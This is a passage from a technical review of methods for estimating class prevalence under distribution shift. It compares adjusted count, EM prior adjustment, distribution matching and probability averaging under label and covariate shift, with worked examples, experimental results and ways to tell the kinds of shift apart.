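What probing adds is the freedom to use a different model at each cut-off. Suppose one model separates low-risk cases well and another separates high-risk cases well. Tasche shows how to combine their scores Z₁ and Z₂ by using the first model's verdicts for cut-offs up to z and the second's above it:

Z = min(z, Z₁) + max(0, Z₂ − z).

If the first model has the lower loss at every cut-off up to z and the second has the lower loss at every cut-off above z, the combined score has a mean squared error no larger than that of either model. Probing also suits learning methods that output only verdicts. *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation* (2022) applies the same idea to support vector machines, which don't naturally produce probabilities, but it estimates a probability for each case rather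 than the prevalence of a population.

In 2022, Tasche wrote that nobody had yet thoroughly tested probing as a way to estimate prevalence, and no such test appears to have followed. González and colleagues, who cite Tasche's analysis, knew of no quantification method that explicitly addressed covariate shift. Moreo's comparison under covariate shift uses probability averaging as an extra reference method but does not list probing as one. The argument for probing is therefore still theoretical. The obvious experiment would compare probing with averaging the scores of a single well-calibrated model trained on the same source labels.

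## How do methods built for label shift perform when the inputs shift?

Most methods for estimating prevalence assume label shift, where each class looks the same in the source and the target and only the class proportions differ. People often apply these methods without knowing which kind of shift they face. Under covariate shift, the methods attribute every change in the mix of cases to a change in class proportions, which can greatly exaggerate the change in prevalence.

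### What each method holds fixed

Adjusted count starts with the share of target cases that a classifier flags as positive. The calculation uses the classifier's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of positives that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives that it flags. Solving the label-shift equation from the previous section for the target prevalence q gives

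q = (Q(yes) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Both rates come from labelled source data, so the method is correct only if they are the same in the target. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, dates the formula to the 1960s at the latest. A probabilistic version uses the classifier's scores instead of its yes/no decisions. It replaces Q(yes) with the mean score in the target, and the two rates with the mean scores of the source's positives and negatives.

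EM prior adjustment is also known as SLD, after Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, who popularised it. It needs scores that are calibrated on the source, where the prevalence is p, and works as follows:

1. Set q equal to p.
2. Multiply the odds of every target score, s/(1 − s), by [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)], and convert the results back to probabilities.
3. Set q to the mean of the new scores. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

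Step 2 applies Bayes' theorem. The odds that a case with features x is positive equal the population odds, q/(1 − q), times the likelihood ratio R(x) = P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0), which measures how much more common x is among positives than among negatives. The method updates the population odds and holds R(x) fixed.

Distribution matching compares whole distributions of scores. It builds separate histograms of the scores of source positives and source negatives, then mixes them in proportions q and 1 − q. The estimate is the q whose mixture is closest to the histogram of target scores. The method therefore assumes that the distribution of scores within each class is the same in source and target. Its variants differ mainly in how they represent the distributions and measure the distance between them. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional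 Data Analysis*, point out that matching with one common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, amounts to maximum likelihood. This makes it closely related to EM prior adjustment, which also maximises a likelihood.

### Fisher consistency

An estimator is Fisher consistent for a family of targets if it gives the exact prevalence for each target when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche treats this as a minimum requirement because an estimator without it can stay wrong however much data one collects. Even a Fisher consistent estimator can have a large error in a finite sample.

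Tasche proves that adjusted count is Fisher consistent under label shift with any classifier, even a poor one, whose predictions are statistically related to the label. EM prior adjustment is Fisher consistent under a wider family of shifts, in which the distribution of inputs within each class may change as long as R(x) does not. CDE-Iterate repeatedly resets the classifier's threshold to suit the latest prevalence estimate and recounts the cases flagged as positive. It is not Fisher consistent even under label shift.

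Tasche illustrates these results with a single feature. In the source, the feature is normally distributed within each class, the class means are two standard deviations apart, and the prevalence is 50%. The table gives the estimates for a target with a true prevalence of 10%, calculated for whole populations.

| Change from source to target | Plain count | CDE-Iterate | Adjusted count | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
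| Label shift | 22.7% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Class distributions change, R(x) stays the same | 22.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| R(x) changes to its square root | 30.8% | 9.1% | 21.9% | 20.2% |

In the last row, the feature has become less informative, and the two methods that are correct under label shift estimate about twice the true prevalence. CDE-Iterate comes closest, but only because its errors happen to cancel here.

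By the same theory, any covariate shift that changes the prevalence breaks EM's assumption, unless the features fully determine the label. Covariate shift leaves η(x) unchanged, and the odds of η(x) are R(x) times the odds for the population. If the prevalence changes, R(x) must change in the opposite direction to keep the product constant. If the prevalence stays the same, so does R(x), and EM remains Fisher consistent.

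### Estimates of 112.5% and 100%

In the three-type example, the true target prevalence is 62%. Suppose a classifier flags types B and C. The source is half positive, so the share of each type within each class follows from the earlier table:

| Type | Share of source positives | Share of source negatives | R | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
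| C | 0.36 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.2 |

The TPR is 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84 and the FPR is 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36. The classifier flags 0.9 of the target, so adjusted count gives

(0.9 − 0.36) / (0.84 − 0.36) = 1.125,

a prevalence of 112.5%. The source's error rates no longer apply, because type B is now more common within both classes. In the target, the classifier flags 96.8% of positives and 78.9% of negatives, and those rates would give the correct 62%. Software often cuts the estimate off at 100%, which hides how badly the calculation has failed.

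The error depends on the threshold. If the classifier flags only type C, the TPR is 0.36, the FPR is 0.04 and the flagged share is 0.2. The estimate is then 50%, which is the source prevalence.

EM prior adjustment starts from the true probabilities here, so its first average is exactly right. The later rounds then spoil it:

| Round | q at start | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Mean over target |
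|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The first round is plain probability averaging. Its result of 0.62 is higher than the 0.50 the method started from, which under label shift would mean that the scores were still too low. The method therefore raises them, which raises the average again. By a condition that Tasche gives, this process can settle between 0 and 1 only if the target means of R and 1/R are both above 1. The mean of 1/R is

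0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.889,

so the estimate keeps rising towards 100%. In the later rounds, each step closes about a ninth of the remaining gap. At the limit every case has a score of 1, including type A, of which only a fifth are positive.

No mixture of the source's two classes can reproduce this target, because type B makes up 70% of the target but at most 48% of either class. The closest fit is the positive class alone, which has fewer As. Distribution matching has the same problem. The Hellinger distance, a common measure of closeness, gets smaller as the sum of √(target share × mixture share) over the types gets larger. This sum is 0.945 for a mixture with the true prevalence of 62% and 0.974 for positives alone, so distribution matching also estimates a prevalence of 100%.

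The earlier example of two normal classes has a true prevalence of 76%. Adjusted count at the usual threshold gives about 155%, and EM again gives 100%.

### Why the estimates overshoot

The probabilistic version of adjusted count shows most clearly why these methods exaggerate. For a score that is calibrated on the source, a little algebra turns its formula into

estimate = p + (E_Q[s] − p) / D,

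where D is the difference between the mean scores of source positives and source negatives. As an earlier section showed, under label shift the average score moves by only a fraction D of the change in prevalence. Dividing by D corrects for that shrinkage. Under covariate shift, the average of the true probabilities has already moved by the right amount, and dividing by D multiplies the change by 1/D.

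In the three-type example, D is 0.288, so the real rise of 12 points is estimated as nearly 42, which gives a prevalence of 92%. If A and B swap their target shares, the prevalence falls to 38%, but probabilistic adjusted count gives 8%, EM gives 22% and adjusted count gives −12.5%. The exaggeration is worst when D is small, meaning the features predict the label poorly. Probability averaging also does worst under label shift when D is small, so assuming the wrong kind of shift causes larger errors with a weak classifier.

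Label-shift methods are much less risky when the prevalence stays the same. A target with 55% A, 5% B and 40% C has a prevalence of 50%, like the source. The first average in EM is 0.50, so the method stops at once with the right answer. Probabilistic adjusted count is also right. Ordinary adjusted count gives 19%, because the verdict does not distinguish the lost Bs from the gained Cs. Matching by Hellinger distance gives 43%.

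All this assumes that the scores equal η(x). If they are slightly wrong, the error in the probability-averaging estimate equals the mean error of the scores, while the methods for label shift can amplify that error.

### An experiment with Amazon reviews

González and colleagues tested these methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They counted four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative, and discarded reviews with three. In each run, they trained a logistic regression on the words of 5,000 reviews and estimated the prevalence in samples of 500. They varied the share of book reviews and the share of positive reviews separately, in both training and test data, with ten training sets and 50 test samples for each combination.

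The table gives mean absolute errors for classifiers trained on data that were half positive. "Same mix" means that the training and test data had the same share of books.

| Training and test categories | Test prevalence | Probability averaging | Adjusted count | Distribution matching | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Same mix | 0.75 | 0.098 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
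| Electronics to books | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.147 | 0.142 | 0.200 |
| Books to electronics | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Electronics to books | 0.75 | 0.213 | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.236 |
| Books to electronics | 0.75 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electronics to books | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| Books to electronics | 0.25 | 0.212 | 0.168 | 0.203 | 0.124 |

When the prevalence stayed at 0.50 and the category switched completely, probability averaging had an error of 0.055 to 0.065, compared with 0.115 to 0.200 for EM. When the category mix stayed the same and the prevalence rose to 0.75, EM was more accurate, with an error of 0.015 compared with 0.098 for probability averaging. González and colleagues conclude that probability averaging is best under "pure" covariate shift, where the prevalence is constant. They prefer EM and probabilistic adjusted count under "mixed"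 covariate shift, where the prevalence changes as well.

The pure setting favours methods whose estimates stay close to the training prevalence. Always estimating 0.50 would have produced no error, since every test sample was exactly half positive. González and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the setting awkward. The setting also cannot test whether a method follows a change in prevalence caused by covariate shift, which is the main reason to estimate prevalence. Moreo's experiment with mixed reviews, in which averaging TransCal's scores gave the best estimates, has the same weaknesses because the prevalence was always close to 0.5.

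EM's large errors in the pure setting must also have a different cause from its failure in the three-type example, because with exact scores EM would have returned 0.50. The likely cause is that a classifier trained on one category gives the other category scores that are too high or too low on average, and the adjustment enlarges this error. The figures for probabilistic adjusted count fit this explanation. When the prevalence rose by 0.25 with the same mix, the average score fell short by 0.098, so it rose by only about 61% as much as the prevalence. Dividing the averaging errors of 0.065 and 0.055 by 0.61 gives 0.107 and 0.090, close to the reported errors of 0.109 and 0.087 for probabilistic adjusted count.

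The theory also doesn't explain why probability averaging did comparatively well after a complete switch. Few reviews of a novel could pass for reviews of a camera, so the source and target hardly overlapped. The classifier had to extrapolate, relying on words such as "excellent" meaning much the same in both categories. An error of about 6 points suggests that this worked fairly well for these two categories, but doesn't show that it would work for others.

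### Was the mixed setting covariate shift?

González and colleagues changed the prevalence by choosing more or fewer positive reviews within each category. Selecting by label changes P(Y | X), as in the earlier example of discarding positive reviews, so the mixed setting is not covariate shift under the definition used here. When the category mix stays the same, the setting is label shift, and EM's error of 0.015 is what we would expect from Tasche's theorem. When the category mix changes too, the setting combines label shift within each category with a change in how common the categories are.

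No method was reliable when both changes were extreme. EM had the largest error of the four methods in the table when going from electronics to books with a prevalence of 0.75, and the smallest when going from books to electronics with a prevalence of 0.25. Probability averaging seems to have had two errors that sometimes offset each other. Suppose a classifier trained on electronics scored books 0.065 too low on average, and its average score moved by only 40% of any change in prevalence. Its estimate would be off by 0.215 at a prevalence of 0.75, where both errors lower the estimate, and by 0.085 at 0.25, where one lowers it and the other raises it. The reported errors are 0.213 and 0.085.

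González and colleagues also tested what they call "local" covariate shift, in which they changed only the number of positive book reviews. The methods that adjust for label shift did worse than under ordinary label shift, while probability averaging and plain counting did better. González and colleagues attribute the improvement to two errors partly cancelling by luck. This test changes P(Y | X) too. Two thirds of the book reviews in the training data were positive, but none were in the test samples with the lowest prevalence. A lukewarm book review that had an even chance of being positive in the training data was therefore certain to be negative in those samples.

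The same reviews could be used for a fairer test. In the full collection, without three-star reviews, about 82% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews are positive. Suppose a classifier were trained on 90% book reviews and 10% electronics reviews and tested on the reverse mix, without selecting reviews by label. The prevalence of positive reviews would fall from about 81% to 71%, entirely because of the change in categories, and both categories would appear in the training data. Under covariate shift, probability averaging should track this fall, while the methods for label shift should tend to exaggerate it.

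### The LeQua 2024 challenge

The largest public comparison is a competition that Esuli, Moreo and colleagues describe in *An Overview of LeQua 2024*. One task was to estimate prevalence under covariate shift, again with Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Of the 5,000 training reviews, 90% were of books, and the training set kept the natural proportions of positive and negative reviews. Each of the 5,000 test samples had 250 reviews, and the organisers varied both the share of books and the share of positives from 0 to 1.

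The table compares the mean absolute errors with those from the competition's label-shift task, which used the same kind of reviews but a different training set. The organisers ran all four methods as baselines.

| Method | Label-shift task | Covariate-shift task |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Distribution matching (Hellinger distance) | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Adjusted count | 0.026 | 0.031 |
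| Probability averaging | 0.102 | 0.107 |

EM had the smallest absolute error of any entry in the covariate-shift task. The official ranking used relative error, and a team called Lamarr won it with a regularised maximum-likelihood method. Methods for label shift appear to handle covariate shift easily, and the method recommended on theoretical grounds appears to fail.

The near-identical columns suggest that the two tasks posed almost the same problem. The organisers chose the share of positives independently of the share of books, so every change in prevalence came from selecting reviews by label. This selection often changed P(Y | X) drastically. If 80% of the training reviews are positive and 20% of a test sample's are, a text with a 50% chance of being positive in training has a 6% chance in the test sample.

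The change in categories may have had little effect on the features. The organisers represented each review by 256 numbers from a language model that they say captures sentiment more than topic. Esuli and colleagues believe this weakened the covariate shift and plan to use other representations in future. The errors of the five best entries fell only slightly as the share of books approached its level in the training data.

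Participants also had 1,000 development samples with known prevalences, drawn in the same way as the test samples. The organisers used such samples to choose the settings of every baseline. They explain that in the label-shift task this moved the estimates from probability averaging towards 0.5, because an estimate near the middle has the smallest average error when the prevalence can be anything. A user with no target labels has no such samples, and settings chosen this way are not the ones that best calibrate scores on the source.

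The results are therefore good evidence that EM works under large changes in prevalence when the relation between text and label within each category changes as label shift predicts, and that it still works when the topics change modestly. They provide little evidence about targets where the prevalence changes because the features change.

### Adapting the methods to covariate shift

The previous section described a weighting that corrects adjusted count for covariate shift in networks. The same weighting also works for distribution matching. Damke and Hüllermeier apply it to a variant of distribution matching that represents each class by a smooth curve instead of a histogram. They report that the combination outperforms earlier methods on network data.

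The three-type example shows why weighting works. After weighting by the true density ratio, the source's positives are 3.2% A, 67.7% B and 29.0% C, and its negatives are 21.1% A, 73.7% B and 5.3% C. A mixture of 62% positives and 38% negatives reproduces the target's mix of types exactly. The drawback, as with adjusted count, is that the method now needs the density ratio.

Outside networks, new methods still assume label shift, including the one that Moreo and colleagues tested in 2026 on 42 collections of text, images and tables.

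## Can unlabelled data show which kind of shift has occurred?

Unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out label shift, but can never rule out covariate shift as long as the source and target features overlap. This matters because assuming the wrong kind of shift can produce a prevalence estimate of 100% when the true prevalence is 62%.

To see why, take any target feature distribution that overlaps with the source and give each case with features x a chance η(x) of being positive. The result has exactly the observed features, and it is covariate shift. Label shift is more demanding. If each class keeps its distribution of features, there must be a single prevalence q such that

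Q(X = x) = q P(X = x | Y = 1) + (1 − q) P(X = x | Y = 0) for every x.

In other words, the target must be a mixture of the source's two classes. The previous section showed that the usual target in the three-type example is not. Solving for q from each type's share of the target gives 112.5% for A, 237.5% for B and 50% for C.

### One set of features, two prevalences

Now suppose the target has 25.6% A, 44.8% B and 29.6% C. All three equations give q = 80%, so label shift fits perfectly. Covariate shift fits too, as it always does, but it implies a prevalence of 58.6%.

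| Type | Share of target | Chance of a positive under covariate shift | Chance of a positive under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.256 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.448 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.296 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| All | 1 | 0.586 | 0.800 |

With a million more unlabelled cases, we could estimate the shares more precisely, but both columns would still fit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that extra target inputs improve the estimate of the feature distribution but can't be used to determine how the labels arose. An assumption helps only by ruling out some of the target distributions that fit the data. Without any assumption, every prevalence from 0 to 100% is compatible with these shares.

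### Testing for label shift

*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) turns the mixture condition into a statistical test. The test checks whether any mixture of the two classes' score distributions fits the target's score distribution. It uses scores, as distribution matching does, because comparing whole feature distributions is impractical when there are many features. If label shift holds, the test rejects it at a rate no higher than the chosen error rate.

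Passing the test is weak evidence for label shift. For example, the coarse score shows only how common type C is. In the usual target that share is 20%, which fits q = 50% exactly, so a test based on the coarse score would never reject label shift here, although a test that separated all three types would. Rejection can also mislead, because in a very large sample the test will detect departures from label shift that are too small to affect the estimated prevalence.

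According to the 2018 paper, the older tests by Saerens and colleagues and by Lipton and colleagues have a similar purpose, but they assume label shift and test only whether the prevalence has changed.

### Assumptions that include both kinds of shift

If unlabelled data aren't enough to tell covariate shift from label shift, one could try an assumption that includes both. In 2021, He, Yang and Wang proposed one such assumption, called factorizable joint shift. It requires the ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y) to equal a product u(x)v(y), where u depends only on the features and v only on the label. It reduces to covariate shift when v is constant and to label shift when u is constant.

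With two classes, the assumption means that the target odds of a positive at every x are the source odds multiplied by the same number k. For the target in the table, k = 1 gives the covariate-shift column and k = 4 gives the label-shift column. Other values fit the features just as well. For example, k = 2 implies a prevalence of 70%, and k = 1/4 implies 34%. Tasche reports that every prevalence between 0 and 1 matches some value of k, so the assumption can't be used to estimate prevalence without a further constraint.

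*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) adds such a constraint. It lets the distribution of features change within each class, but the ratio of target to source density must be the same function of x in every class, and that function must come from a restricted family. Under this constraint, k equals the odds of the target prevalence divided by the odds of the source prevalence. The source odds are 1 here, so k = 2 would require a prevalence of 67%, but the scores computed with k = 2 average 70%. Apart from the extremes of 0 and 100%, the required prevalence and the average score agree only at k = 4. The assumption therefore gives a definite answer, but it no longer covers covariate shift that changes the prevalence.

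Scott's 2019 assumption, covariate shift with posterior drift, is broader still. It requires only that the target's posterior probability be a strictly increasing function of η(x), so cases keep their ranking. Unlabelled data narrow down the prevalence even less under this assumption, because the curve for every value of k satisfies it, as do countless others.

### Sparse joint shift

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, took a different route. Their sparse joint shift allows the label and a few features T to change together in any way, provided the remaining features keep their distribution within each combination of class and T:

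Q(X | T, Y) = P(X | T, Y).

Label shift is the case where T is empty. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a special case in which the chance of disease at a given age changes, but patients of the same age and disease status have the same symptoms as before.

Chen and colleagues based one of their simulations on records of COVID-19 tests. The source and target each had 5,000 younger and 5,000 older people. In the source, 40% of each group tested positive. In the target, 50% of the younger people and 80% of the older people tested positive, as might happen with a variant that is more dangerous to older people.

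To see how the assumption identifies these rates, add an invented symptom. Among younger people, 80% of the infected and 10% of the uninfected have it. Among older people, the figures are 60% and 30%. In the target, 45% of the younger group and 54% of the older group would then have the symptom. Adjusted count, applied to each age group separately, gives

younger: (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%

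older: (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.30) = 80%,

and so the correct overall prevalence of 65%. Adjusted count on the pooled data gives 59%. Tasche suggests using this kind of comparison to check for label shift, which implies sparse joint shift for every choice of T. If label shift held, the grouped and pooled estimates would agree, apart from sampling error.

The prevalence estimate depends on which feature we allow to shift. If we let the symptom shift instead of age, so that the age mix stays the same within each combination of symptom and infection, the same target data imply a prevalence of 35%. Both assumptions reproduce the observed features exactly, and so does covariate shift, which implies 44%.

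Chen and colleagues prove that sparse joint shift identifies the target if the features outside both the true set T and any rival set still distinguish the classes well enough. Here age and the symptom are the only features, so none lies outside both sets. A third feature that did not shift could show which set is wrong. The shift has to be sparse because, once half of the features may shift, two rival sets can together include every feature. Even when its condition holds, the theorem identifies the target only among those that satisfy sparse joint shift, so it does not rule out the covariate-shift answer.

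SEES searches for weights that depend on the label and a few features and make the weighted source features resemble the target's. In the COVID-19 simulation, it correctly selected age. It estimated that the classifier's accuracy differed by 16.7 percentage points between the populations, close to the true difference of 15.5. A label-shift method estimated 26.3 points and a covariate-shift method 1.6. The simulated shift satisfied SEES's assumption, so SEES should do well in this test.

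In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, Tasche (2023) found inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could hamper the search for the best solution, and also worked out when sparse joint shift and covariate shift agree. This depends on whether the density ratio w depends only on T, which can be checked with unlabelled data. If T is age, for instance, w depends only on T when people of the same age have the same mix of other features in both populations. If this condition holds and those other features help to predict the label at every age, the two assumptions are either both true or both false. If it fails, at most one of them is true, provided that no kind of case is certain to be positive or negative.

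In the symptom example, the symptom's frequency among older people rises from 42% to 54%, so the analyst has to choose between the two assumptions. Where w does depend only on T, Tasche would choose covariate shift because it is easier to work with. But the check can't show that either assumption is true, because the features would have exactly the same distribution if every η(x) in the target changed to its square.

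### When the prevalence is already known

Sometimes the prevalence comes from outside the data, as when a bank has a forecast of the share of its borrowers who will default and needs a probability for each borrower that agrees with it. Even a known prevalence does not settle which shift has occurred, because many sets of scores have the same average. For example, the target with 25.6% A, 44.8% B and 29.6% C might have a known prevalence of 70%. Doubling the source odds gives the three types chances of 0.33, 0.75 and 0.95. Multiplying the source chances by a common factor and capping them at 1 gives 0.25, 0.76 and 1. A third possible set is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.87. All three sets rank the types correctly and average 70%, but the chance for type A ranges from 0.25 to 0.50.

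*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares eight ways of making this choice. Its invented example has 17 credit grades and a default rate that rises from 1% in the source to 5% in the target. Banks' capital requirements depend on a roughly concave function of the default probabilities, so the comparison includes the average square root of those probabilities as a simple stand-in for the requirements.

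| Method | Average probability | AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor, capped at 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 0.050 | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Label shift | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Platt scaling, matched to source AUC | 0.050 | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Four other methods using source AUC | 0.049–0.050 | 0.799–0.803 | 0.191–0.192 |

The label-shift formula does not give the required 5% because the target is not a mixture of the source's classes. The last five methods also require the classifier to separate defaulters from other borrowers as well as it did in the source, where the AUC was 0.802. Tasche finds this plausible because a change in prevalence alone does not affect the AUC, and recommends these methods because they give suitably cautious estimates of capital.

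Caution is a sensible goal for a bank, but it differs from accuracy. The example doesn't give true default probabilities for the target grades, so it can show how much the choice of method matters but not which method is right. Covariate shift can also change the AUC.

Tasche suggests that a constant AUC could also help to estimate an unknown prevalence. In the worked case above, however, the AUC is 0.786 under covariate shift and 0.788 under label shift, so a tiny error in the AUC could determine whether the estimated prevalence is 58.6% or 80%.

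### Making the choice explicit

Wu and Resnick built their Calibrate-Extrapolate framework around this choice. In the calibration phase, the analyst labels a sample from a base dataset and estimates the joint distribution of score and label there. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst decides what carries over to a new dataset, either the calibration curve (the rate of positives at each score) or the distribution of scores within each class.

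An earlier section gave their simulation results for methods that keep the calibration curve fixed. Distribution matching instead keeps the class distributions fixed. When that assumption was true, it gave estimates of 60.2% and 60.5% for a prevalence of 60%. When the curve was stable instead, the error depended on the quality of the classifier. Distribution matching gave 63.1% instead of 59.7% with a strong classifier, and 98.0% instead of 33.4% with a weak one.

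Wu and Resnick then estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic in each week of 2022 on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. Their classifier was Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. For calibration, they had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, with five workers voting on each comment. Overall, they estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit.

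The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Assuming fixed class distributions gave more extreme weekly estimates than assuming a stable calibration curve. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption but more toxic under the second.

A change to Perspective API in May 2022 happened to provide some evidence about which assumption was better. The API began giving much lower scores to many comments, and Wu and Resnick calibrated the old and new versions separately on the same labelled comments. Their estimates changed little at the switch when they assumed a stable calibration curve, but fell sharply when they assumed stable class distributions. Toxicity itself is unlikely to have dropped on all three platforms in the same week. Wu and Resnick therefore recommend running two independent classifiers and trusting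 the assumption under which the classifiers' estimates agree.

Agreement between classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a stable calibration curve keeps estimates close to the base prevalence, where two weak classifiers can agree and both be wrong. In the three-type example, the coarse score and a score that gives everyone 0.50 both average 0.50 in the usual target, although the true prevalence there is 62%.

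### Covariate shift on a network

Damke and Hüllermeier assume covariate shift because their labelled and unlabelled cases come from different regions of a network. They call this structural covariate shift. They use the weighted distribution matching described in the previous section and take the weights from the network. A labelled node gets more weight the closer it is to the target nodes. Closeness is the probability that a short random walk, which sometimes jumps back to its start, leads from one to the other. When the setting λ is 1, the weights depend only on closeness, and at lower values every labelled node keeps some minimum weight.

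They tested the method on three citation networks of scientific papers and two networks of Amazon products that people often buy together. The task was to estimate the share of each topic or product category among 100 nodes. To create the shift, they collected these nodes by random walks or outward searches from a starting node. They also tested the method under label shift. The table gives mean absolute errors for the random walks, using the strongest of their four classifiers.

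| Method | Amazon Photos | Amazon Computers | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Distribution matching, no weights | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.094 |
| Distribution matching, λ = 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| Distribution matching, λ = 1 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

With λ = 0.9, the weighted method had the best average rank of the seven methods over the five networks, 1.6, compared with 3.6 for unweighted matching. The gains were small. On the Amazon networks, most of the advantage over probability averaging came from distribution matching itself, which assumes label shift. On PubMed, a citation network, plain probability averaging was clearly better than every other method, which the average rank doesn't show.

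Labelled nodes that are not connected to the target also need some weight. CiteSeer, another citation network, consists of many disconnected pieces, and λ = 1 gives no weight to labelled nodes outside the target's own piece. This raised the error from 0.046 to 0.110 when the target nodes came from an outward search.

Damke and Hüllermeier expected shortest-path weights to suit the outward search better than random-walk weights, but the shortest-path weights did worse. Choosing weights to match how the shift arose is therefore not reliable. Reassuringly, λ = 0.9 did little harm under label shift, where no weighting was needed.

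### Grounds for choosing an assumption

Researchers usually justify an assumption about the kind of shift with the causal argument from the first section. But many records mix causes and effects, and a causal argument about the full features may not apply to a score computed from them. Wu and Resnick, who rely partly on causal reasoning, call the lack of guidance on choosing an assumption the biggest limitation of their work.

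How the data were collected is often a firmer basis for identifying the shift, because it is documented. Damke and Hüllermeier give the example of a case-control study, which fixes the numbers of sick and healthy people in advance. Its data therefore differ from a random sample of the same population by label shift. Selecting data by recorded features produces covariate shift instead. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a social media company that labels comments only from selected accounts, such as those with many followers.

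This argument works only if the features include whatever guided the selection, here the number of followers. A strict cut-off would also remove overlap, because the company would have no labels for small accounts. A sampling plan explains only the differences that the sampling created. If the labelled comments are a year old or come from another country, the relation between features and labels may differ for other reasons. Sampling from another region of a network likewise does not guarantee covariate shift, since people with identical records may hold different opinions in different communities.

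An analyst can check the assumptions directly on a past period that has labels, by estimating its prevalence under each assumption without using the labels and then comparing the estimates with the true prevalence. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check for a classifier's accuracy, using American data on employment and income from different states and on insurance from different years. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

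| Data | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method | Better of two SEES versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Income | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Insurance | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Such a record is useful evidence that sparse joint shift describes these populations better than either pure assumption. The next change may still differ from all the earlier ones, for example if a pandemic or a new product causes it. The check is also uninformative if past shifts were so small that every assumption gave nearly the same estimate. When labels arrive late, as with loans, the most recent period that can be checked may predate the change that matters.

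A few labels from the target are the only evidence about the shift in question. In the worked case, where the candidates are 58.6% and 80%, one could label 50 random target cases and pick the figure closer to the share of positives among them, which would be the wrong choice less than one time in ten. Choosing which cases to label reduces the number of labels needed. Type A has a 20% chance of being positive under covariate shift and a 50% chance under label shift, so 25 labels on type A alone would do about as well.

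Such a test can mislead if the true shift is not on its list of candidates. Under factorizable joint shift with k = 2, for example, a third of type A would be positive, and 25 labels could easily point to either of the two wrong answers. With labels from both populations, Chen and Xia can measure the changes in the features and in P(Y | X) separately, without a list of candidates, but a few dozen labels are too few to measure the change in P(Y | X) precisely when there are many features. If only the prevalence is needed, one can estimate it from a random sample of target labels without knowing which shift occurred.
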